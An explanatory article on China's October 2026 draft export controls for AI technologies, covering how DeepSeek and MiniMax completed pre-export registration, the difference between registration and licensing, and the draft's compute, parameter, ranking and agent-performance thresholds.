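# China's October 2026 clearance of DeepSeek and MiniMax to release and license AI models abroad

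## What happened in October 2026?

On 22 October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV), reported that two Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the steps they needed to publish their models openly and license them abroad. Six days earlier China's commerce and science ministries had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and told companies, with immediate effect, to register any export of those technologies in advance. Some observers took the proposal to mean that China was about to stop supplying AI to the rest of the world. DeepSeek and MiniMax appear to be the first companies publicly named as having gone through the new procedure.

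By then, people outside China had long been using both companies' models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that DeepSeek was not gaining permission to operate internationally for the first time. The proposed rules concern the movement of the underlying technology out of China, which is narrower than foreigners using a Chinese chatbot.

### The two companies

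DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, develops large language models, AI systems that answer questions and write text and computer code. It became famous abroad in early 2025 with a model called R1. Chinese models have since become more popular overseas because they are cheap and keep improving, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). DeepSeek runs a chat app and sells access to its models over the internet, but it also gives models away. Anyone can download the whole of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models (Rong, *No Escape Now: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, 2026). Its MIT licence lets people use, change and resell it for free. On 20 October, after the draft appeared, DeepSeek also gave away DeepInfer, the in-house software it uses to run its models. In the same week it reportedly raised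 $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, also makes language models, as well as models that generate speech and video. Its companion app Talkie and its video generator Hailuo had users abroad well before October 2026. It has published several of its language models for download, including M1 and M2 in 2025. Unlike DeepSeek, it is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and MiniMax's *Monthly Return on Movements in Securities* for October 2026 gives its stock code as 00100. The listing led MiniMax to issue its own formal notice about the registration, so there is a company document to compare with the state media account's report. The notice covers "several" models, some already released and others still to come. Press reports of the notice do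 not name them.

### How a model reaches a user abroad

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. These numbers start out random. During training, a computer runs through enormous amounts of text, has the model predict each next fragment of a word, and adjusts the numbers very slightly to improve the predictions. It repeats this until the predictions are good. When someone types a question, software converts the words into numbers and combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

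The code for this arithmetic is fairly short, and much of it is public. The weights are what the chips, electricity and data paid for, so whoever has the file more or less has the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them. At one byte each they would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. (Running a model of that size is another matter. It takes at least one very expensive server, and this is a large part of why most people rent access instead.)

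Most foreign users never download the model's weights. They use an app or a web page, or they write software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API). Either way, the request goes to a computer the provider controls, which sends back an answer. The provider keeps the weights and can raise the price, refuse a customer or switch the service off.

A developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines, retrain it for a special purpose and pass it on, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. English speakers in the field usually call such a model "open-weight". Chinese official texts say "open source", which some people reserve for releases that also include the training data and code.

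The paid licence falls between those two. It is a contract that lets a particular foreign company use a developer's model on agreed terms. The developer may hand over the weights privately. It may also charge for commercial use of a model that hobbyists can download for free.

Another route is local deployment overseas, which means installing the model on computers outside China. It overlaps with the other routes, which causes much of the confusion about the October rules. A German bank that downloads open weights and runs them in its own data centre is deploying the model locally. So is a Chinese developer that copies its weights to a data centre in Singapore to serve customers there faster, even though those customers see only an ordinary API. Users therefore can't reliably tell from using a model whether the technology has left China.

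### The Catalogue and its three classes

The ministries want to extend China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the Catalogue), which dates from 2001. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law authorizes the commerce ministry, together with other departments, to draw up, change and publish the Catalogue, as the ministry's spokesperson explained in CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026). The ministries also cite the Regulations on Technology Import and Export as a legal basis for the revision.

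The system sorts technology into three classes:

- A prohibited technology may not leave China at all.
- A restricted technology may leave if the exporter obtains a licence. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the draft, stressed this in Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), the post that carried the news about the two companies. In her view the rules would not upset companies' existing plans abroad, because they can apply.
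- Everything else is free to export, and the ministry expects the great majority of AI technology to stay in this class.

The draft would prohibit the export of techniques for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of techniques for using AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The non-AI entries are split the same way. In solar power, for instance, the ministries want to prohibit exports of the technology for producing perovskite and tandem cell modules (newer designs of solar panel), and restrict exports of the engineering know-how for polysilicon plants whose production lines each make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The spokesperson also promised to remove outdated technologies from the list.

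The Catalogue covers technology, and the spokesperson said that it excludes products made with a listed technology. The distinction is clear for a solar panel, because the panel is the product and the method of making it is the technology. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the weights are both what the customer wants and what the state wants to track. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Under that test, an API call to a server in China does not export the model, but installing a restricted model on a foreign server does. For some exports, including open-source releases, the ministries propose a simplified "automatic licence" that would in most cases let a company proceed as soon as it reports the export.

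### From the draft to the close of comments

According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing the revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies before publishing anything. Reuters reported in July that the authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, three large Chinese developers, about possibly restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. That report gave readers some reason to expect tighter restrictions in October.

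The ministries published the draft as Announcement No. 48 on the afternoon of Friday 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce's *Two Ministries Seek Public Comment on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), carried by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the full text. The draft proposes 40 additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment by email, fax or letter on the choice of technologies, the numerical thresholds and the planned exemptions.

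The announcement also introduced an interim requirement that applied before the draft was finalised. From 16 October until the revised Catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology named in the draft must first enter the details in a commerce ministry system. This pre-export registration also covers exports that had begun but were not yet complete. DeepSeek and MiniMax went through this interim procedure. The licensing system for restricted technologies did not yet apply to the AI technologies in the draft, because they had only been proposed for the list.

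The same day, the ministry's spokesperson tried to prevent alarm by describing the revision as routine work aimed at no particular country. Xinhua published the explanation that evening in *The Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), but some coverage was still alarming. By 21 October, Rong's article for the magazine *Nanfengchuang* had "Chinese AI ban" in its headline and opened by describing the planned ban as shaking the world's technology industry. Rong was calmer in the rest of the article, writing that ordinary use of Chinese AI products abroad would continue and that technology already made public through open-source release would stay outside the controls.

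Yuyuan Tantian used the phrase in the title of its post the next night. The account opened by asking whether China was about to stop exports of AI technology, a question it said was circulating in the markets and foreign policy circles. Only one sentence, near the top, covers the news about the two companies. The account wrote that since the policy came out, DeepSeek and MiniMax had smoothly carried out the registration formalities and had completed open-sourcing and licensing for overseas use. It gave no dates for the registrations and named no models. In most of the long text that follows, the account argues that the draft sets boundaries and leaves normal business alone.

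The post went up late on 22 October. Upstream News (2026), a Chongqing outlet, carried a copy under the same title, time-stamped 23:13, and at 23:57 the financial news service Yicai ran a flash headlined *DeepSeek and MiniMax Have Completed Open-Sourcing and Overseas Licensing* (2026). Some later coverage, including Cailian Press's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Abroad* (2026), gives the date as 23 October, but the time stamps show that this is wrong.

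On Friday 23 October, Reuters reported the news in English, in a story that AsiaOne ran as *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). The story referred to "state approval", whereas the Chinese post refers to registration. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. Yuyuan Tantian published a second post that day, saying that internet users overseas were urging other Chinese developers of open-source models to follow the two companies. In the evening, MiniMax said in a stock exchange notice that it had completed the commerce ministry's registration under Announcement No. 48 for the open-source release and overseas licensing of the models concerned, according to Yicai's *MiniMax Completes Technology Export Registration* (2026).

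MiniMax's shares closed more than 16% higher that day, according to Renmin Caixun's *MiniMax Completes Export Registration for Several Models* (2026). The notice came out after trading in Hong Kong had ended, so it cannot explain the rise. Yuyuan Tantian's report from the night before is the more likely cause, though a one-day move in a single stock could have other causes.

The comment period ended on 15 November as planned. The next day, the newspaper *Global Times* published a commentary by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *The "Export Barrier" Label Won't Stick to China* (2026). It defended the draft against foreign criticism and cited DeepSeek and MiniMax as proof that Chinese companies could still release models abroad. The researcher treated formal implementation as still to come.

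There is no sign that the ministries had published a final Catalogue by early December 2026. The firmest evidence is the 16 November commentary, so a final text may have come out in the following weeks with little notice, though that is not very likely. If none did, the 23 AI technologies remain proposals whose thresholds and exemptions the ministries can still change, and companies that want to export them still have to register first.

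## Did the two companies receive an approval or complete a registration?

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration. Neither the Yuyuan Tantian post nor MiniMax's stock exchange notice mentions an approval, and the published interim rules include no step at which an official approves an export. English-language reports of "approval" were overstated but had some basis, because a company may not export a listed technology until it has registered, and the commerce ministry may have more control over registrations than the published rules show.

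### How a registration became an approval

Yuyuan Tantian named no source and wrote only that it had learned of the news. It wrote in the first half of the key sentence that the two companies had smoothly carried out *dengji shouxu*. *Dengji* is the everyday Chinese word for registering, and *shouxu* means formalities or paperwork. To report an approval, the account could have used *pizhun* (approve) or *xuke* (permit or license). Both words occur in Announcement No. 48. *Xuke* is part of the term for the proposed automatic licences, and the ministries use *pizhun* when they mention that they themselves had approval to start the consultation and the registration scheme.

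In the second half of the sentence, the companies have completed *kaiyuan* (open-sourcing) and *haiwai shouquan shiyong*. The second phrase almost certainly means that the companies were licensing their technology to others. *Shouquan* is the normal business term for licensing a patent or a piece of software to a customer, and the companies are the subject of the verb. The ministries also use almost the same phrase in Announcement No. 48 for a Chinese owner who licenses intellectual property to a user abroad. But *shouquan* can also mean authorising someone to do something, so the phrase could be misread as saying that the state had authorised the companies to operate overseas.

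This ambiguity may explain some of the English wording. Stan translated the second half as "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", although the Chinese doesn't mention obtaining rights. In the Reuters story that AsiaOne ran, the companies "won state approval for global use" of their models, with no mention of registration. "Global use" is also broader than open-sourcing and licensing, since it would include foreigners who use a model through an API. The News International's *China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment* (2026) combines both versions in one sentence, stating that the companies completed registration procedures and also secured approval. A reader would naturally assume these were two separate steps.

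Chinese outlets stayed closer to the original. Cailian Press went a little further than the post, reporting that the companies had made it through the compliance process for open release and overseas licensing, but it described a procedure the companies had followed and reported no decision by the ministry.

### What the interim rules require

Anyone who exports one of the 40 technologies in the draft must register, and the ministries make no exception for small companies. The ministry's spokesperson said that exporters should judge for themselves whether a planned export is covered, and that they can consult the two ministries if they have difficulty.

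This limits what anyone can infer from the October news. A company registers a model because it thinks the draft might cover it, or because registering is less risky than wrongly assuming the draft doesn't. The registration does not show that officials tested the model or found that it exceeds any of the draft's thresholds.

An exporter of a listed technology has to register in four situations:

- It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
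- It keeps ownership but licenses the technology for use abroad.
- The owner of a technology in China, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign party. A foreign takeover of a Chinese AI developer could count even if no file leaves the country.
- The ministry requires registration in some other situation, by issuing a notice or in a similar way.

The ministries do not list open-source release as a separate situation. The closest match is licensing for use abroad, because a licence such as MIT gives permission to everyone, including foreigners. MiniMax seems to have read the rule this way, since it treated registration in its notice as necessary for both open-sourcing and overseas licensing.

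The exporter enters basic information about itself and the recipient, the destination country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. This is easy enough for an ordinary licence to one foreign customer, but an open release has no particular recipient or destination and is usually free. The ministries did not explain in the announcement how a company should describe the recipient when anyone can download the model.

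A company may combine several technologies in one registration if it is sending them to the same recipient at the same time. Otherwise, it should generally file separate registrations. MiniMax has several models and perhaps several foreign licensees, so it could have filed one registration or several.

The registration requirement also covers unfinished exports, so a company that had signed a licence in September but not yet handed over the weights would have to register first.

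The duty will end when the revised Catalogue takes effect, but the ministries have set no date for that. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on a person familiar with the discussions, that China could finalise the proposals before 2027 and publish implementation guidance afterwards. Companies might therefore have to apply for licences for a while without detailed instructions. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now care most about getting clearer operating guidance.

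### Registration and licensing compared

Before October 2026, Chinese companies already had to register their contracts when they exported freely exportable technology, as the Ministry of Commerce explained when it last revised the list, in *Spokesperson Answers Questions on Adjusting the Catalogue* (2025). The interim duty falls between that routine registration and the licence for restricted technology. The time limits in the table come from the Regulations on Technology Import and Export and the ministry's rules on registering technology contracts.

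| | Contract registration | Pre-export registration | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which technology | Anything outside the Catalogue | The 40 technologies in the draft, until the revised Catalogue takes effect | Restricted technology on the Catalogue |
| When the exporter files | Normally within 60 days after the contract takes effect | Before the export | Before serious negotiations, and again after signing |
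| What officials do | Record the contract and issue a certificate | The announcement describes no step | Review the technology, then the contract |
| Time limit for officials | 3 working days | None in the announcement | 30 working days, then 15 |
| Express power to refuse the export | No | No | Yes, at both stages |

The licence is much the heaviest of these procedures. In its ordinary form, without the simplifications that the ministries now propose for some AI exports, it works like this:

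1. The exporter applies. Commerce officials look at trade policy, and science officials look at the technology, including whether its export would endanger national security. They have 30 working days to approve or reject the application.
2. If they approve it, the exporter receives a letter of intent. Only then may it hold substantive negotiations with the foreign customer and sign a contract.
3. The exporter submits the signed contract. Officials have 15 working days to check that it is genuine and to decide whether to allow the export.
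4. The ministry issues the licence, and the contract takes effect on that day.

This adds up to 45 working days at most, or about nine weeks, excluding the negotiations. Only four full working days passed between Announcement No. 48 and Yuyuan Tantian's report of the two registrations. Officials could hardly have carried out two ordinary licence reviews in that time, though they had consulted leading companies about the draft beforehand and so may have known roughly what to expect.

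The interim registration collects similar information to contract registration, but early enough for the ministry to intervene. A company that registers a contract 60 days after it takes effect may already have delivered the technology, and by then the ministry can do little about the export.

### Can the ministry refuse a registration?

The registration clause does not expressly allow the ministry to refuse a registration. It contains no criteria for accepting or rejecting an entry, no waiting period, no appeal process, and no penalty for exporting without registering. Going by the published text, a company that has entered accurate details has met the requirements of the interim rules.

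The ministry may be able to stop an export. The spokesperson gave three purposes for the scheme: to learn which exports companies are planning, to manage them more scientifically, and to guard against potential export risks. Yuyuan Tantian repeated only the first two. To guard against risky exports, the ministry needs some way of acting on what it learns from the form.

The Chinese government probably has the legal power to block a registered export. The Foreign Trade Law has long allowed the commerce ministry, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily restrict or ban the export of a particular technology that is not on the Catalogue, on grounds such as national security. Registrations would help the ministry decide when to use that power, but informal pressure seems more likely in practice. An official could phone the company and ask it to wait, and few Chinese AI developers would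 ignore the request.

It is also unclear whether the online system accepts a complete entry automatically or an official has to confirm it. If an official has to confirm it and sometimes declines, "approval" would be a fairer description of what the two companies obtained. The published rules, however, describe something closer to a compulsory notification.

### What MiniMax and DeepSeek have said

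MiniMax's notice of 23 October is better evidence than the post, because a listed company is accountable for the accuracy of what it tells investors. Nancai Zhixun's *MINIMAX-W Completes Technology Export Registration for Several Models* (2026) describes the notice as a voluntary announcement, a label Hong Kong-listed companies use for news that the listing rules don't specifically require them to publish. MiniMax therefore chose both the timing and the wording, which refers to registration.

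Yicai and Jiemian News report the notice in nearly identical terms, presumably because both copied from it. In their wording, MiniMax had completed the registration formalities it needed to open-source the models and license them overseas.

MiniMax claimed less than the Yuyuan Tantian account, which wrote that the companies had completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing. MiniMax said that only the paperwork was complete and that some of the models were not out yet, so it can't have finished open-sourcing all of them. Where the two versions differ, MiniMax's is more reliable.

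The notice also shows that a developer can register a model before launching it. This makes the scheme less burdensome, because the company can complete the form while it is still testing the model. Neither MiniMax nor the ministries have explained whether the company must register again if the model changes before release.

The inclusion of models already released is harder to explain, since the rule does not cover technology that is already open source. MiniMax may have released some of them only through its API and kept the weights private. It may want to sell foreign companies commercial rights that a model's free licence does not include. Or it may have registered everything to be safe, which would be sensible for a company that has to judge for itself what a week-old rule covers.

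DeepSeek appears to have made no public statement about its registration, so the only evidence that it registered is one sentence from Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. That sentence is probably right, because MiniMax confirmed the part about itself the next day, and the account would have little reason to invent the part about DeepSeek in a story about a ministry procedure.

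It is much less clear what DeepSeek registered. Rong places DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the world's ten most capable models, which would be enough to restrict it under the draft. But Rong concludes that the new rules would have no real effect on it because DeepSeek has already published it in full. The registration may concern an unreleased model or the DeepInfer software, which DeepSeek gave away between the draft and the post. Yuyuan Tantian's sentence does not rule out the software, since it does not contain the word "model".

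### What is not public

The published accounts leave out most of what another developer would want to know before following the two companies:

- **The models.** Neither the post nor the notice gives their names or exact number.
- **The recipients.** Nobody has named a foreign licensee or a destination country, though both are among the details that an exporter has to enter.
- **Any conditions.** Neither text mentions limits on customers, uses or countries. This is only weak evidence that there were none, since a short notice to investors and a reassuring post are both places where such limits could easily go unmentioned.
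- **The reason for registering.** The companies have not said which entry in the draft they thought might apply to their technology.

The founder of an AI start-up told Cailian Press that the two registrations give the whole industry a model of compliance to follow. Before the draft, the founder said, smaller companies had to judge for themselves how far they could go, and many held back overseas. The draft gives them numbers to check against, but they still have to judge for themselves whether to register. Without seeing what DeepSeek or MiniMax filed, they can learn little from the two registrations except that two large companies completed them quickly.

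It is also unclear whether the registered models will need licences once the Catalogue is final. The ministries have not said whether a registration will count as a licence or remain valid after the interim period. Under the published draft, this would depend on the model and how it is provided abroad. A model whose weights are already public would need no licence. A developer that later wants to open-source a model meeting the criteria for restriction could use the proposed automatic licence.

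A private licence to a foreign company looks more difficult. The ministries propose automatic licences for certain biomedical technologies when the Chinese owner licenses them abroad but keeps ownership. They list no such general exemption for AI. If the final version keeps this difference, a developer that registered an overseas licence for an unpublished model in October may have to apply for permission to complete the deal, unless it delivers the weights before the revised Catalogue takes effect.

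## Which AI technologies would the draft ban or restrict?

The draft would ban exports of AI models trained on China's most protected data, advanced agents built for sensitive state uses, and techniques for using AI to write malicious code. It would restrict exports of the largest and most capable language models, most other advanced agents, AI chip designs, and the technology for linking very large numbers of chips. DeepSeek and MiniMax most likely registered because one of their models might rank among the world's ten best, the vaguest of the draft's tests.

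### The AI entries by group

Announcement No. 48 divides the 23 AI technologies into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries list each technology in an annex, and the table gives the entries that published summaries describe. Some cells cover several technologies. The table places chip design under computing clusters and the two cybersecurity entries under information processing, which is an inference from the group names.

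| Group | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on core data and then offered as a service | Models trained on important data and then offered as a service; the core technology of models that meet a test of compute, size or rank |
| Agents | Agents above the performance thresholds that serve specially or mainly highly sensitive uses | Other agents above the thresholds |
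| Chips and computing clusters | None reported | Design of AI processors, flash memory and working memory above set technical levels; technology for running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |
| Information processing | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |

The other 17 entries cover cell and gene therapies, small interfering RNA drugs, the modification of disease-causing microbes, and the manufacture of polysilicon, wafers and solar cells, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

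The ministry said that 14 of the 40 technologies would be prohibited and 26 restricted, but it did not give separate figures for AI. Yicai Global's summary implies that three of the five biomedical entries and at least one solar entry are prohibitions, which leaves at most 10 prohibited AI technologies. The table shows at least three, so between 13 and 20 of the 23 AI technologies would be restricted. The existing Catalogue's restricted list is also much longer than its prohibited one, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes in its translation of the July 2025 version.

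The two cybersecurity entries show how the ministries choose between banning and restricting a technology. The draft would ban programs that keep rewriting malicious code so that antivirus software can't recognise it. These are useful mainly to attackers, and the ministry's spokesperson warned that armed groups or criminals could use them to attack critical infrastructure. The draft would only restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities, because software companies also need it to fix their own products. An AFP report, published by Deccan Chronicle as *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026), describes the restricted list as including technologies "with hacking capabilities", which is fair but leaves out the defensive use.

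Most of the entries have specific technical indicators, according to the spokesperson's answers, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan to Prohibit or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026). The main exceptions among the known AI entries are the two that depend on training data.

### Models trained on protected data

Under the draft, a large model would be a prohibited technology if its developer trained it on China's core data and offered it as a service. If the developer used important data instead, the model would be a restricted technology. Yuyuan Tantian stressed that the number of parameters does not affect the classification. Even a model small enough to run on a laptop would need an export licence if its training data included important data.

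Both terms come from the Data Security Law of 2021, which grades data by how much harm its misuse could do. Article 21 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the national economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The law requires stricter management of core data than of any other data.

The law doesn't define important data. It requires the national authorities to coordinate a catalogue of it, and regions and government departments to draw up detailed catalogues for their own areas and industries. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect in January 2025, added a general definition. Data is important if it concerns particular fields, groups or regions, or reaches a certain precision or scale, and if tampering, destruction, leaks or illegal use could directly endanger national security, the running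 of the economy, social stability, or public health and safety.

English readers can easily miss that core data and important data are separate classes. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) translates core data as "national key sensitive data", which could also describe important data.

A general chatbot trained mostly on public web pages, books and code probably involves little or no data of either class. The rule matters more for specialised models, such as one a power company trains on detailed records of its grid or one a mapping firm trains on precise survey data. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages word for word. Anyone with the weights can try this as often as they like. Small models memorise too, which may be why the ministries set no minimum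 size.

The rule will be hard to apply in borderline cases. None of the published summaries mentions a minimum amount of data, so a single important dataset among thousands might be enough to bring a model under the rule. Officials can't reliably tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on, so they would have to rely on the developer's records. The developer may not know whether its data counts as important, since many of the catalogues are not public. Under China's 2024 rules on sending data abroad, a company can assume for the purposes of the security assessment that its data is not important, unless the authorities have told it or publicly announced otherwise. It is unclear whether a company exporting a model could make the same assumption.

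### Three tests for large models

A developer that has used no protected data still has to check the model itself. The controls would apply to a model's weights, source code and other core parts, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stan (2026), in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*. Those parts would be restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

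- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability is at a "world-leading level". A note in the annex defines this as the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer that quotes the Chinese text.

**Training compute.** A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. Developers rarely publish the total for a training run, but outsiders can estimate it:

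training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads during training. For each token, the computer performs two operations per active parameter, multiplying by the parameter and adding the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Active parameters are the ones the model actually uses for a given token. Most large Chinese models divide much of their network into sections called experts and send each token through only a few of them, so the active parameters are a small fraction of the total. For a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

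6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 9% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. To reach it, the developer would have to train the same model on about 330 trillion tokens, or train a model with about 560 billion active parameters on the same 30 trillion tokens.

Older Chinese models, whose developers published both figures, are even lower. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3% of the threshold. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, is at about 3%.

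The time needed for such a run gives another sense of scale. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI developers have used for training, manages roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 of them would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, so this test probably affects few of their models today. (American rules have used the same number.)

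The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, on which developers now spend a lot of compute after the initial training. In this stage, the model attempts problems and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. If the ministries count this compute, as the plain meaning of "training" suggests they should, the totals for recent models will be higher than the formula gives. The model in the example would exceed the threshold only if reinforcement learning used about ten times as much compute as the initial training.

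The **parameter count** is the easiest test to apply, since the developer knows the number and anyone who downloads the weights can check it. Rong applies the threshold to total parameters, which is the natural reading of the Chinese term. This choice matters for a model like ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu says has 2.4 trillion parameters in total but uses less than 3% of them at a time. If the ministries counted only active parameters, ERNIE 5.0 would have fewer than 72 billion and fall far below the threshold.

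Using total rather than active parameters can also lead to mistakes in the compute calculation. Multiplying DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion total parameters by 30 trillion tokens and by six gives 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times the threshold. The true figure is almost certainly well below the threshold. Even 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens would give 30% of it.

Total parameter count is a fairly poor guide to how capable a model is. A developer can add experts with little extra compute, because each token still passes through only a few of them, and can as easily stop at 1.9 trillion parameters to stay under the limit. The draft would therefore restrict a mediocre model with 2 trillion parameters, but would restrict a much better one with 400 billion only if it met one of the other tests.

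**Rank.** The top-ten test is the only one of the three that measures capability directly, so it can apply to an excellent small model. It also adjusts automatically as models improve, while the fixed numbers will soon be out of date. The lawyers Yuyuan Tantian interviewed said officials had kept adjusting some of the AI entries during the few months of drafting to keep up with the industry.

But a developer can't be sure whether its model is in the top ten. The annex note, as Token Runner gives it, refers to mainstream public evaluations without naming one. Some well-known rankings use votes from users who compare two anonymous answers, while others average test scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so the same model can easily be sixth on one list and fifteenth on another. According to the Bloomberg reporting that Stan cites, the relevant evaluations cover safety as well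 as performance, so a middling model might qualify because it is unusually good at refusing dangerous requests.

The ministries would also have to decide whether "top ten" means ten list entries, ten models or ten developers. Evaluators often list several versions of one model, or the same version at different levels of effort, and three or four entries from a single company can push other companies' models down the list.

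A model's rank also depends on what other companies do. Rong notes that America's four AI giants have released new models in quick succession since the autumn, and each release can push a Chinese model out of the top ten. A developer whose model is ninth could wait a few weeks for it to fall to eleventh and then export it without a licence, though a customer might not want to wait. A developer negotiating a deal for an eleventh-placed model might end up needing a licence if a rival withdraws a model, or an evaluator changes its method, before the export.

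An unreleased model does not appear on any public ranking. Read literally, the ranking threshold would miss a highly capable model whose developer wants to license it privately to a foreign company, if it fell below the other two thresholds. The ministries could close this gap by requiring developers to run the public tests themselves before export.

The compute and parameter thresholds are clear because developers know both figures for their own models. The rank threshold still leaves companies guessing what regulators want, although Yuyuan Tantian presents all three as clear numbers that prevent this. The ministries could fix most of the problem by naming two or three rankings and the date on which a model's position counts.

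### Which current models meet the tests?

The ministries name no models in the draft. Token Runner declined to guess which models the draft would cover, but Rong and the Western news agencies classified a few. The table combines their figures with those that Baidu and MiniMax have published. The judgements on compute are estimates.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | 2 trillion parameters? | Top ten? | 10^26 FLOP? |
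|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | More than 2 trillion | Yes | Not needed | Probably not |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | More than 2 trillion | Yes | Not needed | Probably not |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | 2.4 trillion | Yes | Not needed | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | No | Yes, according to Rong | Probably not |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | 230 billion | No | Unlikely by late 2026 | No |

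Three of the five qualify on size alone, so their rank doesn't matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro qualifies only if it passes the top-ten test. Rong doesn't name the ranking used for the "yes" in the table, so another observer could reasonably reach a different answer.

In Rong's view, the exemption for technology that is already public covers the open-source versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Baidu has kept the weights of ERNIE 5.0 private, so it is the clearest example in the table of a model that the new rules would restrict.

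MiniMax-M2 is in the table because its size is public, though it is no longer new. When MiniMax released it in October 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open-weight models. It had about a ninth of the parameters needed to meet the size test, which shows how much the draft relies on the ranking test to cover capable models that are cheap to run.

### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching the web, writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. The draft has two sets of thresholds for agents, which Rong sets out in detail. Under the first set, an agent technology would be restricted if it meets any one row of this table in full:

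| Ability | Scale | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps | At least 80% accuracy in dividing the task, and at least 90% success on the steps |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents work at the same time | They take no more than twice as long as a single agent, and are at least 85% consistent |
| Tool use | At least 200 tools from other companies | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, and at least 90% success when combining three or more |

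Some of these thresholds are easier to meet than they look. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its steps would complete a chain of 20 without a failure only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), assuming failures are independent and it can't retry. So an agent could meet the planning threshold and still be too unreliable for a lot of work.

The time limit for teams of agents is hard to interpret. If it compares a team with one agent doing the whole job, 60 agents could take twice as long as one and still qualify, which would be a strange definition of advanced technology. The limit makes more sense if each agent has its own share of the work and the test is how much coordination slows them down. Moonshot AI was already advertising teams of up to 100 agents with its Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026.

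Like the top-ten test, the percentages depend on what the tester chooses to measure. An agent might succeed at 95% of steps in booking travel but 60% in repairing software. Without a standard set of tasks, two honest companies with equally good agents could reach opposite conclusions about whether they need a licence.

Rong expects the first set of thresholds to matter mainly to large companies, and names the office and productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. These companies could need a licence to transfer the technology abroad or install it there.

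The second set concerns agents that make fast decisions in changing surroundings. Here the technology has to meet all of these conditions:

- It plans at least 20 steps ahead or runs at least 10 agents at once.
- It makes complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units.
- It beats 90% of humans on a standard game benchmark.

Rong thinks these are aimed at technology with military uses, which seems right, since a system that can direct ten units in a battle game might be adapted to direct ten drones. But game companies have built such systems too. Rong mentions Tencent's Juewu, NetEase's Fuxi laboratory and the start-up Inspir.ai, whose systems play games such as *Honor of Kings* and *StarCraft II* better than nearly all professionals. The companies could still sell their games abroad, but they would need a licence to export the underlying decision engine.

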